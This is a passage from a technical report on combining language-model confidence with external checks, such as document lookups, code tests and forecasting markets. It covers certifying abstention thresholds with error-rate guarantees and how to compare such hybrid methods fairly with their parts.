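FRANQ computes every signal for every claim, whereas Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, fetched outside evidence only when a model expressed doubt, much like the rules for deciding when to search. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice medical questions. Each model first wrote out its reasoning without choosing an answer. It then checked each option separately against that reasoning and marked it true, false or unknown. If it marked any option unknown, the system looked up that option in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and the model judged all the options again with the definitions added.

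On 1,000 questions from MedReason, a medical question set, the second stage raised the share of options that GPT-5.5 judged correctly from 92.0% to 96.2%, and the share for DeepSeek-R1 from 91.1% to 93.4%. Ranjan and colleagues attribute these gains to the definitions.

The published counts don't fit that explanation. DeepSeek-R1 marked only 14 of the 3,996 options as unknown, so the second stage applied to at most 14 questions, with 56 options in total. But a gain of 2.3 percentage points is about 92 options. Either the second stage ran on more questions than the paper describes, or something else changed the verdicts. For GPT-5.5, the gain is about 168 options. The model had marked 95 options as unknown, and 64 of those became correct, so most of the gain came from options it had not marked as unknown.

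The second prompt may account for some of this. The first prompt told the model to use only its own written reasoning and judge one option at a time. The second asked it to compare all the options, told it that exactly one was correct and let it use medical knowledge more freely. Ranjan and colleagues ran a control in which the model judged the options again without definitions, and only one verdict out of 400 became correct. But the control covered 100 questions, and at GPT-5.5's overall rate of unknowns, only about ten of them would have reached the second stage.

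The study also has no version that looks up definitions for every question, so we can't tell whether the model's doubt is useful for anything beyond saving searches. The nearest comparison gave GPT-5.5 a ready-made explanation for every question, built from a medical knowledge graph. The model judged 92.9% of the options correctly, counting unknowns as errors. When it gave a definite verdict, it was right 96.0% of the time, almost the same as the 96.6% after the two-stage procedure.

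### Running code

Failing a valid test proves that a program is wrong, but passing a set of tests is weaker evidence that it is right. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of wrong programs would also pass. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are right and all of those pass. If 20% of the wrong ones also pass, a program that passes has an 88% chance of being right. If the tests are stricter and only 1% of the wrong ones pass, the chance is 99.3%.

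Tests can catch errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives an example in which CodeLlama wrote two programs for the same task with similar average token confidence. One passed the tests, and the other failed because it checked only adjacent elements. But poorly chosen tests can miss this kind of mistake. For example, a program that looks for repeated numbers in a list by comparing only neighbours works on every sorted list, so it would pass if the tests used only sorted lists, even though it fails on 2, 1, 2.

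In *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Oehri, Rossi and colleagues (2025) combined test results, token probabilities and agreement among samples into one probability that an answer is correct, using logistic regression by default. On programming tasks, they report an AURC 9% to 18% lower than with entropy or token probabilities alone. Removing the test results reduced coverage by 3 to 5 percentage points at a target error rate of at most 5%.

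Oehri and colleagues didn't compare the combination with the tests alone, and they used unit tests to decide which programs counted as right. If these were the same tests, a rule that accepted every passing program would make no errors by that measure, so adding confidence could not lower its error rate. If they were different tests, the gain depends on how much the two sets overlap, which they don't explain. They also don't name the language models or programming benchmarks, and most of the e-mail addresses listed on the paper are placeholders. This is very weak evidence that confidence adds anything to test results.

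Running code doesn't always provide outside evidence. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write several programs for a task and a set of test inputs. Their system runs every program on every input and groups programs that always give the same outputs. It refuses the task if no group is large enough or, in another version, if the entropy across groups is too high. Nobody supplies the correct outputs, so this is a form of semantic entropy that treats a program's behaviour as its meaning. By this report's definitions, it is an uncertainty signal, and it can't detect a misreading of the task that all the programs share.

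Running the programs is still useful because two programs can look very different and do the same thing. But a bad test input can make equivalent programs appear to disagree. If the task is to compute the nth Fibonacci number, three correct programs might respond to n = −1 with an error message, a zero and an endless recursion. Zhou and colleagues therefore drop inputs that make many programs crash or produce many different outputs. They report that their method's precision was on average 26.5 percentage points higher than the best competing method's. Precision is the share of refused tasks that the model would probably have failed, so it doesn't account for tasks that the system accepts but the model would probably fail. They also report F1 scores, which take those tasks into account.

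The choice of uncertainty signal matters a lot for code. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), semantic entropy correlated at only −0.24 with a partial-credit measure of correctness for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. A score that also measured how far apart the sampled programs were correlated at −0.62. A hybrid that beats semantic entropy on code may therefore still do worse than a better uncertainty signal used alone.

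### Adding a language model to an existing forecast

In forecasting, a prediction market or a group of forecasters has often already given a probability, and the question is whether to adjust it using a language model's own probability. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) studies this on 4,974 yes/no questions with known outcomes. The external forecasts came from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. Four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, gave their own probabilities without seeing the external forecast or searching for information.

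Let g be the external forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), so λ is the share of the distance that we move towards the model. Write d = f − g for the disagreement and e = g − y for the external forecast's error. The Brier score of the combination is the average of (e + λd)², which is

E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²].

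The combined forecast's expected squared error is lowest at λ = −E[de]/E[d²], where it is E[de]²/E[d²] below the external forecast's. The model can help whenever its disagreement is correlated with the external forecast's errors, even if the model is less accurate overall. Knowing how often or how strongly it disagrees isn't enough to tell whether it helps.

Suppose a market gives a 70% chance to each of twenty events. A model gives 50% to ten of them, of which six happen, and 80% to the other ten, of which seven happen. The model's Brier score is 0.235, slightly worse than the market's 0.230. But the market's forecast is too high for the ten events the model puts at 50%. The formula gives λ = 0.4, so the combined forecasts are 62% and 74%, with a Brier score of 0.226.

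Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts, and they compared the hybrid with both of its parts.

| Method | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Best combination of the four models | 0.0873 |
| External forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Hybrid, same weights for every source | 0.0743 |
| Hybrid, weights adjusted for each source | 0.0732 |

The best language model was 25% worse than the external forecast, but adding the models to that forecast improved it by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Recalibrating the external forecast by the same method used for the hybrid lowered its score only to 0.0756, so better calibration explains little of the gain.

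The weights depend on how much the models' disagreements would have corrected each source's earlier forecasts. When a source has n resolved questions, its own weights count for n/(n + 50) and the weights fitted to all sources count for the rest, so a source with 50 resolved questions gets an equal mix of the two. More flexible methods, which also used features such as the time until the outcome, had slightly lower Brier scores, but the differences were not statistically significant.

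The models' stated confidence poorly predicted when they would beat the external forecast, with an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.50, compared with 0.68 for a score based on past comparisons with that forecast. A model's high confidence can be justified even when its prediction adds nothing, because the market forecast already reflects the same information.

The models added more where fewer people had contributed to the external forecast. The average λ was 0.20 among the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 among the quarter with the most. If the market probability were 70% and every model's forecast were 55%, the combined forecast before recalibration would be 67% with a λ of 0.20 and 69.6% with a λ of 0.03. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that larger crowds may leave less useful information for the model to supply, but participation wasn't randomly assigned, so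 other differences between the questions could explain the pattern.

Showing the models the external forecast made them more accurate, improving their Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but it cut the possible gain from combining the two forecasts by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models' forecasts moved towards the external one, which raised the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.84. This is a reason to collect a model's answer and confidence before showing it the result of a check.

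The evidence that the hybrid works on new questions is weaker. On 1,173 later, held-out questions, its Brier score was 0.0023 lower than the external forecast's, close to the earlier gain of 0.0025, but the confidence interval included zero (−0.0004 to 0.0049). The language models also made all their forecasts after the events. The researchers used only questions dated at least 31 days after each model's reported training cutoff, but they can't rule out that some outcomes leaked into the training data.

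### How much a check leaves for confidence to add

The value of confidence depends on how many wrong answers the check passes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 600 are right and the check passes all 600. Confidence is high for 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, whether or not the wrong ones pass the check. The table gives the total loss, using the hospital's losses of 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for a refusal. It leaves out any loss from running the checks.

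| Wrong answers that pass the check | Accept if the check passes | Accept if the check passes and confidence is high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 832 | 1,108 |
| 20% | 1,440 | 1,260 |

With the near-perfect check, requiring high confidence prevents 3 errors but refuses 150 correct answers, so the hospital should ignore confidence once it has the check's result. With the weaker check, the same requirement prevents 60 errors while refusing the same number of correct answers, which is worthwhile.

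Confidence can still reduce the total loss when the check is nearly perfect. If each check adds 1 to the loss, checking every answer gives a total of 1,832. Refusing the 450 low-confidence answers unchecked and checking only the rest lowers the total to 1,658. When the check is a thorough but slow set of tests, confidence might be useful only for reducing the number of checks in this way.

Document checks and most forecasts are much less complete, so the model's confidence can add more to them, but only if the model has relevant information. In the forecasting study, the external forecasts for financial questions from Yahoo Finance had a Brier score of 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Adding the language models lowered the score by only 0.0003, apparently because they couldn't predict those outcomes either.

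The table also assumes that confidence separates right from wrong equally well among answers that pass the check. If the wrong answers that pass are mistakes the model makes consistently, 75% of them might have high confidence, the same share as among the right answers. Requiring high confidence after the weaker check would then prevent 20 errors instead of 60, and the total loss would rise from 1,440 to 1,580.

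## Setting thresholds that keep the error rate below a target

The hospital may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate, such as at most 5% of the answers its assistant gives, than to put a number on the harm from a wrong dose. The thresholds for accepting, checking and refusing were based on losses and are reliable only if the assistant's probabilities are accurate. To enforce a cap on errors, the hospital can instead *certify* a threshold by counting errors in its calibration set. The score then only has to rank the answers, not be a calibrated probability.

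### Certifying one threshold

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the score of every answer in the calibration set.
2. For a candidate threshold, count the n answers it accepts and the k errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for a lucky sample.
4. Repeat for the other candidates, and keep the most permissive threshold whose bound is no higher than the target.

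The usual bound is the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It is the highest error rate R at which k or fewer errors among n answers would still have a probability of at least δ:

R⁺ = the largest R for which P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Here δ is the risk of a false certificate that the hospital will tolerate, so δ = 0.05 corresponds to 95% statistical confidence. If 3 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate is 7.6%, so the threshold fails a 5% target even though the observed error rate is 3%.

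The probability of seeing no errors in n accepted answers is (1 − R)ⁿ, so if none are seen, the upper bound on the error rate R is 1 − δ^(1/n). With δ = 0.05, this bound is at most 5% when n is at least log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4, so certifying one fixed threshold takes 59 accepted answers without an error. With one error, it takes 93. A set of 300 accepted answers can include at most 8 errors, or 2.7%, for the threshold to be certified.

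The guarantee assumes that calibration answers and future answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. The hospital's future questions must be like another draw from the pool that supplied its calibration questions. The binomial formula also requires independent draws. Fifty rewordings of one question about paracetamol provide much less evidence than fifty different questions. For this reason, Balaji (2026) used only one solution per problem at a time when certifying thresholds for solutions to maths problems in *Certified by Abstention*.

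### The price of a second threshold

A threshold that should fail has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. Suppose the hospital tests 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes. If the tests were independent, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes could be as high as 99%. Real thresholds accept overlapping sets of answers, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

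The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, which keeps the total risk of a false certificate below δ however the tests are related. A rule that accepts an answer only if its confidence and its check score both pass has two thresholds. Ten possible values for each make 100 pairs, so if δ is 0.05, each pair must be tested at the 0.0005 level.

| Rule | Candidates | Accepted answers needed if none is wrong |
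| --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold fixed in advance | 1 | 59 |
| One score, ten thresholds | 10 | 104 |
| Two scores, ten thresholds each | 100 | 149 |
| Three thresholds, ten values each | 1,000 | 194 |

The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but the correction also allows fewer errors. A pair of thresholds that accepts 300 answers can include only 3 errors, compared with 8 for a single fixed threshold. If the check gives only a pass or a fail, there is no second threshold to choose, and most of this disadvantage disappears.

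If the hospital first merges the two signals into one score, it has to search for only one threshold instead of a pair. But it has to fit the combiner on different labels from the ones it uses to set the threshold, because changing the combiner changes which answers each threshold accepts.

Those separate labels can cancel the saving. Suppose the hospital has 300 graded answers and uses 100 to fit the combiner. If it tests ten thresholds with a Bonferroni correction, it needs 104 error-free answers out of the remaining 200, or 52%. If it instead searches 100 pairs of thresholds using all 300 answers, it needs 149, or 50%. Merging may still help by moving errors lower in the ranking, but it clearly reduces the required share only if the hospital also avoids the correction, in which case it needs 59 out of 200, or 30%.

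### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high at each candidate threshold, and certifies the threshold if the test rejects that hypothesis. One of the paper's methods tests the candidates in an order chosen before looking at the calibration labels. It runs each test at the full significance level δ and stops at the first threshold it can't certify. It can therefore certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. This means the method needs no further correction for multiple testing, even if the error rate goes up and down along the sequence.

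For two signals, the hospital could fix a path through the grid that gradually loosens both thresholds. A more flexible version gives each pair of thresholds a share of δ and, whenever a pair passes, moves its share to the neighbouring pairs. Angelopoulos and colleagues used such a method to set two thresholds for an image classifier, with 1,001 possible values for each and 8,000 calibration images. The procedure failed in 10% of trials, the full rate allowed by δ = 0.1, whereas the Bonferroni correction typically fails much less often than δ allows.

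Ordered testing ends at the first threshold that fails, so it shouldn't start with the strictest thresholds, which accept too few answers to pass. Balaji therefore starts at a threshold expected to accept several times the minimum number of answers. If it started right at the minimum, a single error would end the search.

Balaji compared ordered testing with a Bonferroni search over up to 20 thresholds, using seven small open models and three scores for each. The calibration sets had only 67 to 158 maths problems, the tolerated risk of a false certificate was 10%, and the target error rate was three-quarters of each model's overall rate. Ordered testing had higher coverage in all 21 combinations of model and score, and raised the mean from 5% to 16%. It also raised the share of calibration sets that produced any certificate from 10% to 28%, but most still produced none.

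Later work lets the tester check results as they come in. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) describes an adaptive version of Learn then Test that drops weak candidates early and runs more tests on promising ones. This version treats each test as a series of bets. For a 5% target, a bettor could start with a stake of 1, multiply it by 1/0.95 after every right answer and lose everything after a wrong one. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the bettor makes no profit on average, so a large profit is evidence that the rate is below 5%.

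*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the highest value the stake has reached can be converted into a valid test result at any time. For δ = 0.05 the stake has to reach 20, which again takes 59 right answers in a row. With more cautious bets, some of the stake can be left after an error, but it grows more slowly. Betting still requires a minimum number of graded answers, but a pharmacist who grades them one at a time can stop as soon as a threshold passes.

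### Certified thresholds in recent systems

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies the four steps to a single uncertainty score. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B's right answers at a 15% error target. An earlier method that compares each new answer with the calibration set kept 49%. These figures are shares of the right answers, not coverage, and a trial counts as zero if its test error exceeds the target.

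COIN can also use a simpler bound than Clopper–Pearson, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(log(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate. This bound is never tighter, and certifying a 5% error rate with it takes 600 error-free answers instead of 59. Yet for one model at a 25% target, it appeared to keep 92% of the right answers, compared with 79% for Clopper–Pearson. The scoring described above probably explains this, because a more cautious threshold can't accept more answers but can have fewer trials that count as zero.

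Dong and Shinnou (2026) report actual coverage for a very similar method in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. The table shows their results on CommonsenseQA with semantic entropy and the Clopper–Pearson bound, averaged over 100 random splits of the questions into equal calibration and test sets.

| Model | Error rate without refusals | Coverage at 5% target | At 10% | At 15% | At 20% |
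| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 86.5% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 76.6% | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 60.8% | 77.0% | 87.4% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 13.2% | 46.8% | 64.6% |

The 100% for Qwen2.5-14B is no achievement, because accepting everything already meets a 20% target.

Neither paper's experiments fully match its theory. COIN's formal rule keeps a threshold only if all stricter ones also pass. But the strictest threshold may accept just one answer, and the upper bound on the error rate is then 95% even if that answer is right, so the rule would usually certify nothing. The procedure COIN describes for practical use picks the largest threshold that passes, without correcting for testing many thresholds. Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with a Bonferroni correction, but their algorithm tests every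 observed score at the full δ. They call this fixed-sequence testing, although the algorithm continues after a failure and fixed-sequence testing should stop there.

Searching for a threshold without a correction probably did little harm here. The means and spreads suggest that, for the models that were certified in every split, the test error exceeded the 10% target in 10% to 13% of splits. About 12% would be normal even for a single fixed threshold that only just passed, because the test half is itself a random sample. An uncorrected search could do more harm with smaller calibration sets.

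Both methods certify uncertainty signals, so neither is a hybrid. *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, by Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, comes closer, with a system that checks whether language models have misquoted verses of the Qur'an or Hadiths, the recorded sayings of the Prophet Muhammad. The system combines seven runs from several model families and gives no verdict on a passage when too many runs disagree with the majority. Its score merges disagreement within and between models before the threshold is set. The number of dissenting runs can take at most seven values, so correcting for the search over thresholds adds little. At a 5% target, seven candidate thresholds would need 97 error-free answers.

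Rushdi and colleagues used 60% of the labelled passages to choose the threshold, with a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the threshold search. Accuracy reached 94% at 56% coverage, and they report that the bound's guarantee extends to this region. At 86% coverage, the system beat the task's leaderboard score, but that score comes from a different set of passages and from systems that had to judge every one.

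With fewer labels, certificates become rare. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested the stated confidence of eleven small open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, with 200 calibration questions for each. At a 20% target, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark received a certificate, and none did at 10%. In two of the three, the overall error rate was already below 20% (8% and 12%), so the model could have answered every question. Refusals brought the error rate below the target only in the third case, Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where it fell from 21.5% to 14.2% with 43.6% of questions answered.

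### What a certificate leaves open

A weak score can still receive a valid certificate, though usually at low coverage, so a certificate is not evidence that the score is good. If a score is pure noise, however, every threshold has the same error rate as answering everything, and the procedure will almost never certify a lower one. In Balaji's simulation of a model with 16% errors and a 12% target, a score with an AUROC of 0.76 allowed the system to accept half of the answers after about 500 calibration problems. With an AUROC of 0.66, 3,000 problems were not enough. Comparing coverage at the same target therefore shows whether a hybrid is better than its parts.

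The 5% or 10% risk of a false certificate (δ) is a share of all calibration sets, including those that produce no certificate. If a procedure issues a certificate in a fraction F of calibration sets, up to δ/F of those certificates can be false. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.5% of cases, and 52% of those certificates were false, though mostly by a small margin. This probably also happened in Dong and Shinnou's results, where Vicuna-13B received a certificate for the 5% target in 14 of 100 splits but had an average test error of 5.5% in those splits. An operator therefore needs to know both δ and how often the procedure issues a certificate.

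Some guarantees cap accepted errors as a share of all questions, including those the system refuses, rather than as a share of accepted answers. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which describes a system for translating sentences into formal logic, uses this kind of cap. If the cap is 5% and the system answers 20% of questions, a quarter of the accepted answers could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so a threshold chosen from one set may give an error rate above the cap.

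Even an average guarantee is hard to obtain for selective risk. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which an earlier method fails because it takes the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable. The paper's fix starts from a threshold with a known safety margin and loosens it by a limited number of steps. This limit can be strict. If the safe threshold accepts half of 1,000 calibration answers with 2% errors and the target is 5%, one of the paper's formulas lets the search accept at most 14 more answers.

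All these guarantees are also averages over questions. Suppose 90% of the accepted answers are about adult doses, with 2% errors, and 10% are about children's doses, with 32% errors. The overall error rate is 5%, but the answers about children's doses are too unreliable to use. The hospital could certify the two groups separately, with at least 59 accepted calibration answers in each. It also has to grade the answers carefully, because a certificate can only limit errors that the grading catches. Dong and Shinnou's grading, for example, could miss errors because it counted a free-text answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference answer.

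The guarantee may not hold if the questions differ from those used to set the threshold. Balaji set thresholds on maths problems, with each model's overall error rate as the target, and applied them to other benchmarks. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new questions were harder, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. In the median case, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate for answering everything, so the old threshold barely reduced it. A new judge model or an updated medicines reference can also break the guarantee, because the same check score may then correspond to a different chance of error. The hospital would need to certify its threshold again with new scores.

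Using the score to choose among answers also breaks the guarantee. Balaji had two models produce 32 solutions per problem and kept the one with the highest score. In the cases with enough certificates to measure, the error rate of accepted solutions rose to as much as 1.52 times the target. Calibrating on solutions chosen the same way restores the guarantee, but coverage then fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four main cases.

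## How to compare a hybrid fairly with its parts

To find out whether a check improves the hospital assistant's decisions, we have to compare the hybrid against confidence alone and against the check alone, on the same questions and at the same total cost. One possible measure is coverage at a certified error rate, but most studies instead report AURC, AUROC or the risk at a chosen coverage. These measures can rank the rules differently, and a flawed comparison can make a useless hybrid score well on all of them.

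### AURC and AUGRC

AURC depends on how often the model is right as well as on how well the score orders its answers. If a model is right 90% of the time and its score is useless, its expected risk is 10% at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.10. A model that is right only 60% of the time but has a perfect score gets almost the same AURC, 0.09. AURC therefore doesn't show that the first system needs a better score and the second a better model. Excess AURC, which subtracts the best AURC possible at the model's accuracy, still depends on accuracy. A useless score has an excess AURC of 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%.

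AURC can also improve when the ranking gets worse, because it gives more weight to confident errors. Among 1,000 answers, an error at rank 1 adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 500. In the first section's table of ten answers, the errors are at ranks 4, 8 and 10, which gives an AUROC of 0.76 and an AURC of 0.153. If the errors were at ranks 6, 7 and 8 instead, AUROC would fall to 0.71 but AURC would improve to 0.146.

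Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a measure without this property. They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all questions, not just the accepted ones, and call the result the generalized risk. It equals coverage times selective risk. The area under its curve, AUGRC, is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

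where a is the model's accuracy. The second term is the area that remains even with a perfect ordering, and the first is the area that ordering mistakes add. AUGRC is also half the probability that, of two answers picked at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. For the ten answers it is 0.050 + 0.045 = 0.095, and moving the errors to ranks 6, 7 and 8 raises it to 0.105. An error at rank 1 of 1,000 counts only twice as much as one at rank 500.

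The choice of measure affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On one dataset of small photographs, a method had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than another but a worse AURC, because it made a few confident errors, mostly on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. AURC may therefore magnify the effect of faulty labels.

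Studies of language models have been slow to adopt AUGRC. In 2026, Phalod still used AURC, and Phillips and colleagues used excess AURC. Xue and colleagues reported the area under an accuracy curve, which carries the same information as AURC.

AURC's emphasis on confident errors can also be useful. When several rules score the same answers, their accuracy is the same, so AUGRC puts them in the same order as AUROC. But an operator may care mostly about the highest-ranked answers. With errors at ranks 6, 7 and 8, the assistant's risk at half coverage is zero, compared with 20% for the original order. At 70% coverage, the original order is better, with a risk of 14% compared with 29%. We can't tell from a single area which order the hospital should want, so a comparison should report the risk at the coverages people would actually use. AUGRC is more useful when the rules also change the answers,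 because higher accuracy then improves the score in a predictable way.

AURC values from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers compute the area differently. Phalod starts the curve at 100% risk for zero coverage and joins the points with straight lines, which would raise the AURC of the ten answers from 0.153 to 0.188. With 1,000 answers, the difference is below 0.001. Ties can matter much more. In the earlier example of a risk floor, 400 of 1,000 answers tie at zero entropy, and 40 of the 400 are wrong. If the sorting program puts those 40 last within the tie, the curve stays at zero risk up to 36% coverage. Averaging over random orders within each tie gives the correct risk of 10%.

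### Rules with two thresholds

When we lower the threshold on a single score, answers join the accepted set in a fixed order, which gives one risk–coverage curve. A rule with two thresholds has no such order, so it can have different risks at the same coverage. Suppose the assistant accepts an answer only if its confidence and its check score both pass. With a loose threshold on confidence and a strict one on the check, it might accept 600 of 1,000 answers with 30 errors. With a strict threshold on confidence and a loose one on the check, it might accept a different 600 with 48 errors. Coverage is 60% in both cases, but the risk is 5% in the first and 8% in the second. If we plot every pair of thresholds, we get a band of points instead of a single curve.

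If we draw the hybrid's curve along the lower edge of this band and use the test answers to find that edge, the hybrid tends to look better than it is, because the edge includes pairs that were merely lucky. For example, if 20 pairs each accepted a separate set of 600 answers with a true risk of 5%, the lowest measured risk would be about 3.3% on average. Real pairs share many of their answers, so the bias is smaller, but a single score doesn't benefit from it because it has only one threshold for each coverage.

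The remedy is to fix a path through the band on validation data:

1. Compute the coverage and risk of every pair of thresholds on the validation answers.
2. For each coverage on a list, such as 50%, 60% and 70%, keep the pair with the lowest risk among those that reach that coverage.
3. Apply the chosen pairs unchanged to the test answers, and plot the coverage and risk that result.

Coverage on the test answers will differ a little from the target, so the single score's threshold should be set to give the same coverage that the hybrid actually reaches.

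For a rule that checks only doubtful answers, we need to track the number of checks as well as coverage and risk, because two settings with the same coverage and risk might use 100 and 400 checks. We can hold the share of checked questions fixed, as Xue and colleagues did, or choose the path by total loss. In the second approach, we pick several ratios of the refusal loss to the error loss and, for each, keep the setting with the lowest total loss on the validation answers, including the loss assigned to checks.

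### Counting coverage

Suppose the assistant produces 1,000 answers. It accepts 700 without checking them, and 28 of these are wrong. Another 150 pass a check, and 9 of these are wrong. It refuses the remaining 150. It has answered 850 questions with 37 errors, so coverage is 85% and selective risk is 4.4%. Leaving out the answers that passed a check gives 70% coverage and 4.0% risk, which are the figures for a system that refuses everything it would have checked. Reporting 85% coverage with 4.0% risk would be wrong because the two figures come from different sets of answers.

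The fair comparison is with confidence alone at 85% coverage. Suppose confidence alone also accepts 850 answers, 51 of them wrong, for a risk of 6.0%. The hybrid accepts 14 fewer wrong answers, which reduces the loss by 140 units at the hospital's loss of 10 per error. But suppose it ran 250 checks, of which 150 passed and 100 failed, and each added 0.5 to the loss. The checks would add 125 units in total, so the overall loss would fall only from 810 to 795. If each check added 0.56 or more, the hybrid would have no advantage, despite its lower risk at the same coverage.

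If a pharmacist answers the refused questions, a study may report 100% coverage for the whole system, but it then has to include the pharmacist's time and errors for every rule it compares. Any comparison also has to treat replies that contain no answer the same way for every rule. Such replies caused the apparent reversal in DeepSeek-R1's confidence.

### Missing and weak baselines

A hybrid can look impressive because the study doesn't report how the check performs alone. In the earlier bell-curve example, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.760, and their equally weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.864 when the within-class correlation was 0.3. If the check is the stronger score, the hybrid gains 0.104 over confidence but only 0.008 over the check, and a study that reports only confidence and the hybrid will show only the larger gain.

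A check that only passes or fails an answer still has a risk–coverage curve. If it passes 700 of 1,000 answers and 21 of those are wrong, accepting a random subset of the passes has an expected risk of 3% at any coverage up to 70%. A hybrid may get below 3% at 50% coverage by using confidence to choose among the passes. This doesn't help an operator who wants 70% coverage, because that requires accepting every pass. If the check is a judge model, the probability it assigns to a pass is a stronger baseline than its verdict.

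The hybrid may also use more computation. Suppose it draws ten samples from each of two models, while the baseline draws ten from one. If a model would repeat its answer 70% of the time, the match rate from ten samples has a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.10 from twenty. Some of the hybrid's gain could therefore come from less noise rather than from the second model's different knowledge. The baseline should get twenty samples, or the hybrid five from each model. Hamidieh and colleagues equalized their comparison this way.

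When the check is a search or a test run, we can't count every method's budget in samples, so the comparison has to use price or waiting time. The same money might instead buy a better answering model. A better model changes accuracy as well as the ranking of answers, so we should compare the options by total loss or by risk at the same coverage.

Researchers often tune the hybrid with labelled data but leave the single signals at their default settings. Even the choice between similar baselines can decide the result, as it did when Phalod compared the self-check with the averaged and the summed likelihood. Xue and colleagues found that the best formula for self-consistency varied with the model and the question set, so a default formula may be a weak baseline. The single signals should get the same labelled answers and about as many tuning attempts as the hybrid. Any stated probabilities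 used in the comparison also need recalibration, because otherwise the hybrid gets credit for a correction that would have worked just as well on one score.

### Mismatched and reused answers

Two signals are hard to compare if they score different answers, as the summed likelihood and the self-check sometimes did in Phalod's study. A score can have a higher AUROC because it ranks answers better or because its model's errors are easier to spot. To compare scores, we should apply them all to the same answer for each question and use the same labels. If a method has to choose its own answers, we can compare only the complete systems.

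Dropping questions has a similar effect. Suppose a search finds nothing for 200 of 1,000 questions, and the assistant is wrong on 80 of those and on 80 of the other 800. If the evaluator drops the 200 because they have no check score, the hybrid appears to have an error rate of 10% at full coverage. The true rate across all 1,000 is 16%, and the hybrid has scored only 80% of them. The evaluator should keep all 1,000 questions and either treat an empty search as a separate check result or count those questions as refusals.

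Trying many hybrids on the test data and reporting the best one also exaggerates the gain. Suppose 17 combiners are exactly as good as the best single score, and each measured difference in AUROC has an independent random error of 0.015. The best of the 17 will appear to gain about 0.027. The bias is usually smaller because combiners built from the same scores have correlated errors, but 0.027 is as large as many reported gains. This inflation also affected Chauhan and colleagues' results. Choosing one combiner on validation data and testing only that one avoids it.

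Training a combiner on the same answers as its probe, as Phillips and colleagues did, can bias the comparison for or against the hybrid. The combiner gives the probe too much weight, which can make the hybrid perform worse than it needs to on separate test answers. Testing the hybrid on the training answers instead makes it falsely appear to beat its parts.

Cross-validating the probe lets us fit the combiner without a second set of labels. We split the training answers into parts, score each part with a probe trained on the others, and fit the combiner to those scores. We then retrain the probe on all the training answers for use on new questions. Answers to rewordings of the same question have to stay in the same part, or the probe will score answers nearly identical to ones it was trained on.

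### Graders that favour one rule

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Grading errors do little harm to a comparison if they are unrelated to the scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive what happens to AUROC in this case. Let q be the share of answers graded right that are right, and s the share of answers graded wrong that are wrong. If the grading errors are independent of the score among right answers and among wrong answers, their formula simplifies to

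measured AUROC = ½ + (q + s − 1)(true AUROC − ½).

With q and s both at 0.95, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.77 and one of 0.84 as 0.81. The gap shrinks by a tenth, but apart from sampling noise, the better score still has the higher measured AUROC.

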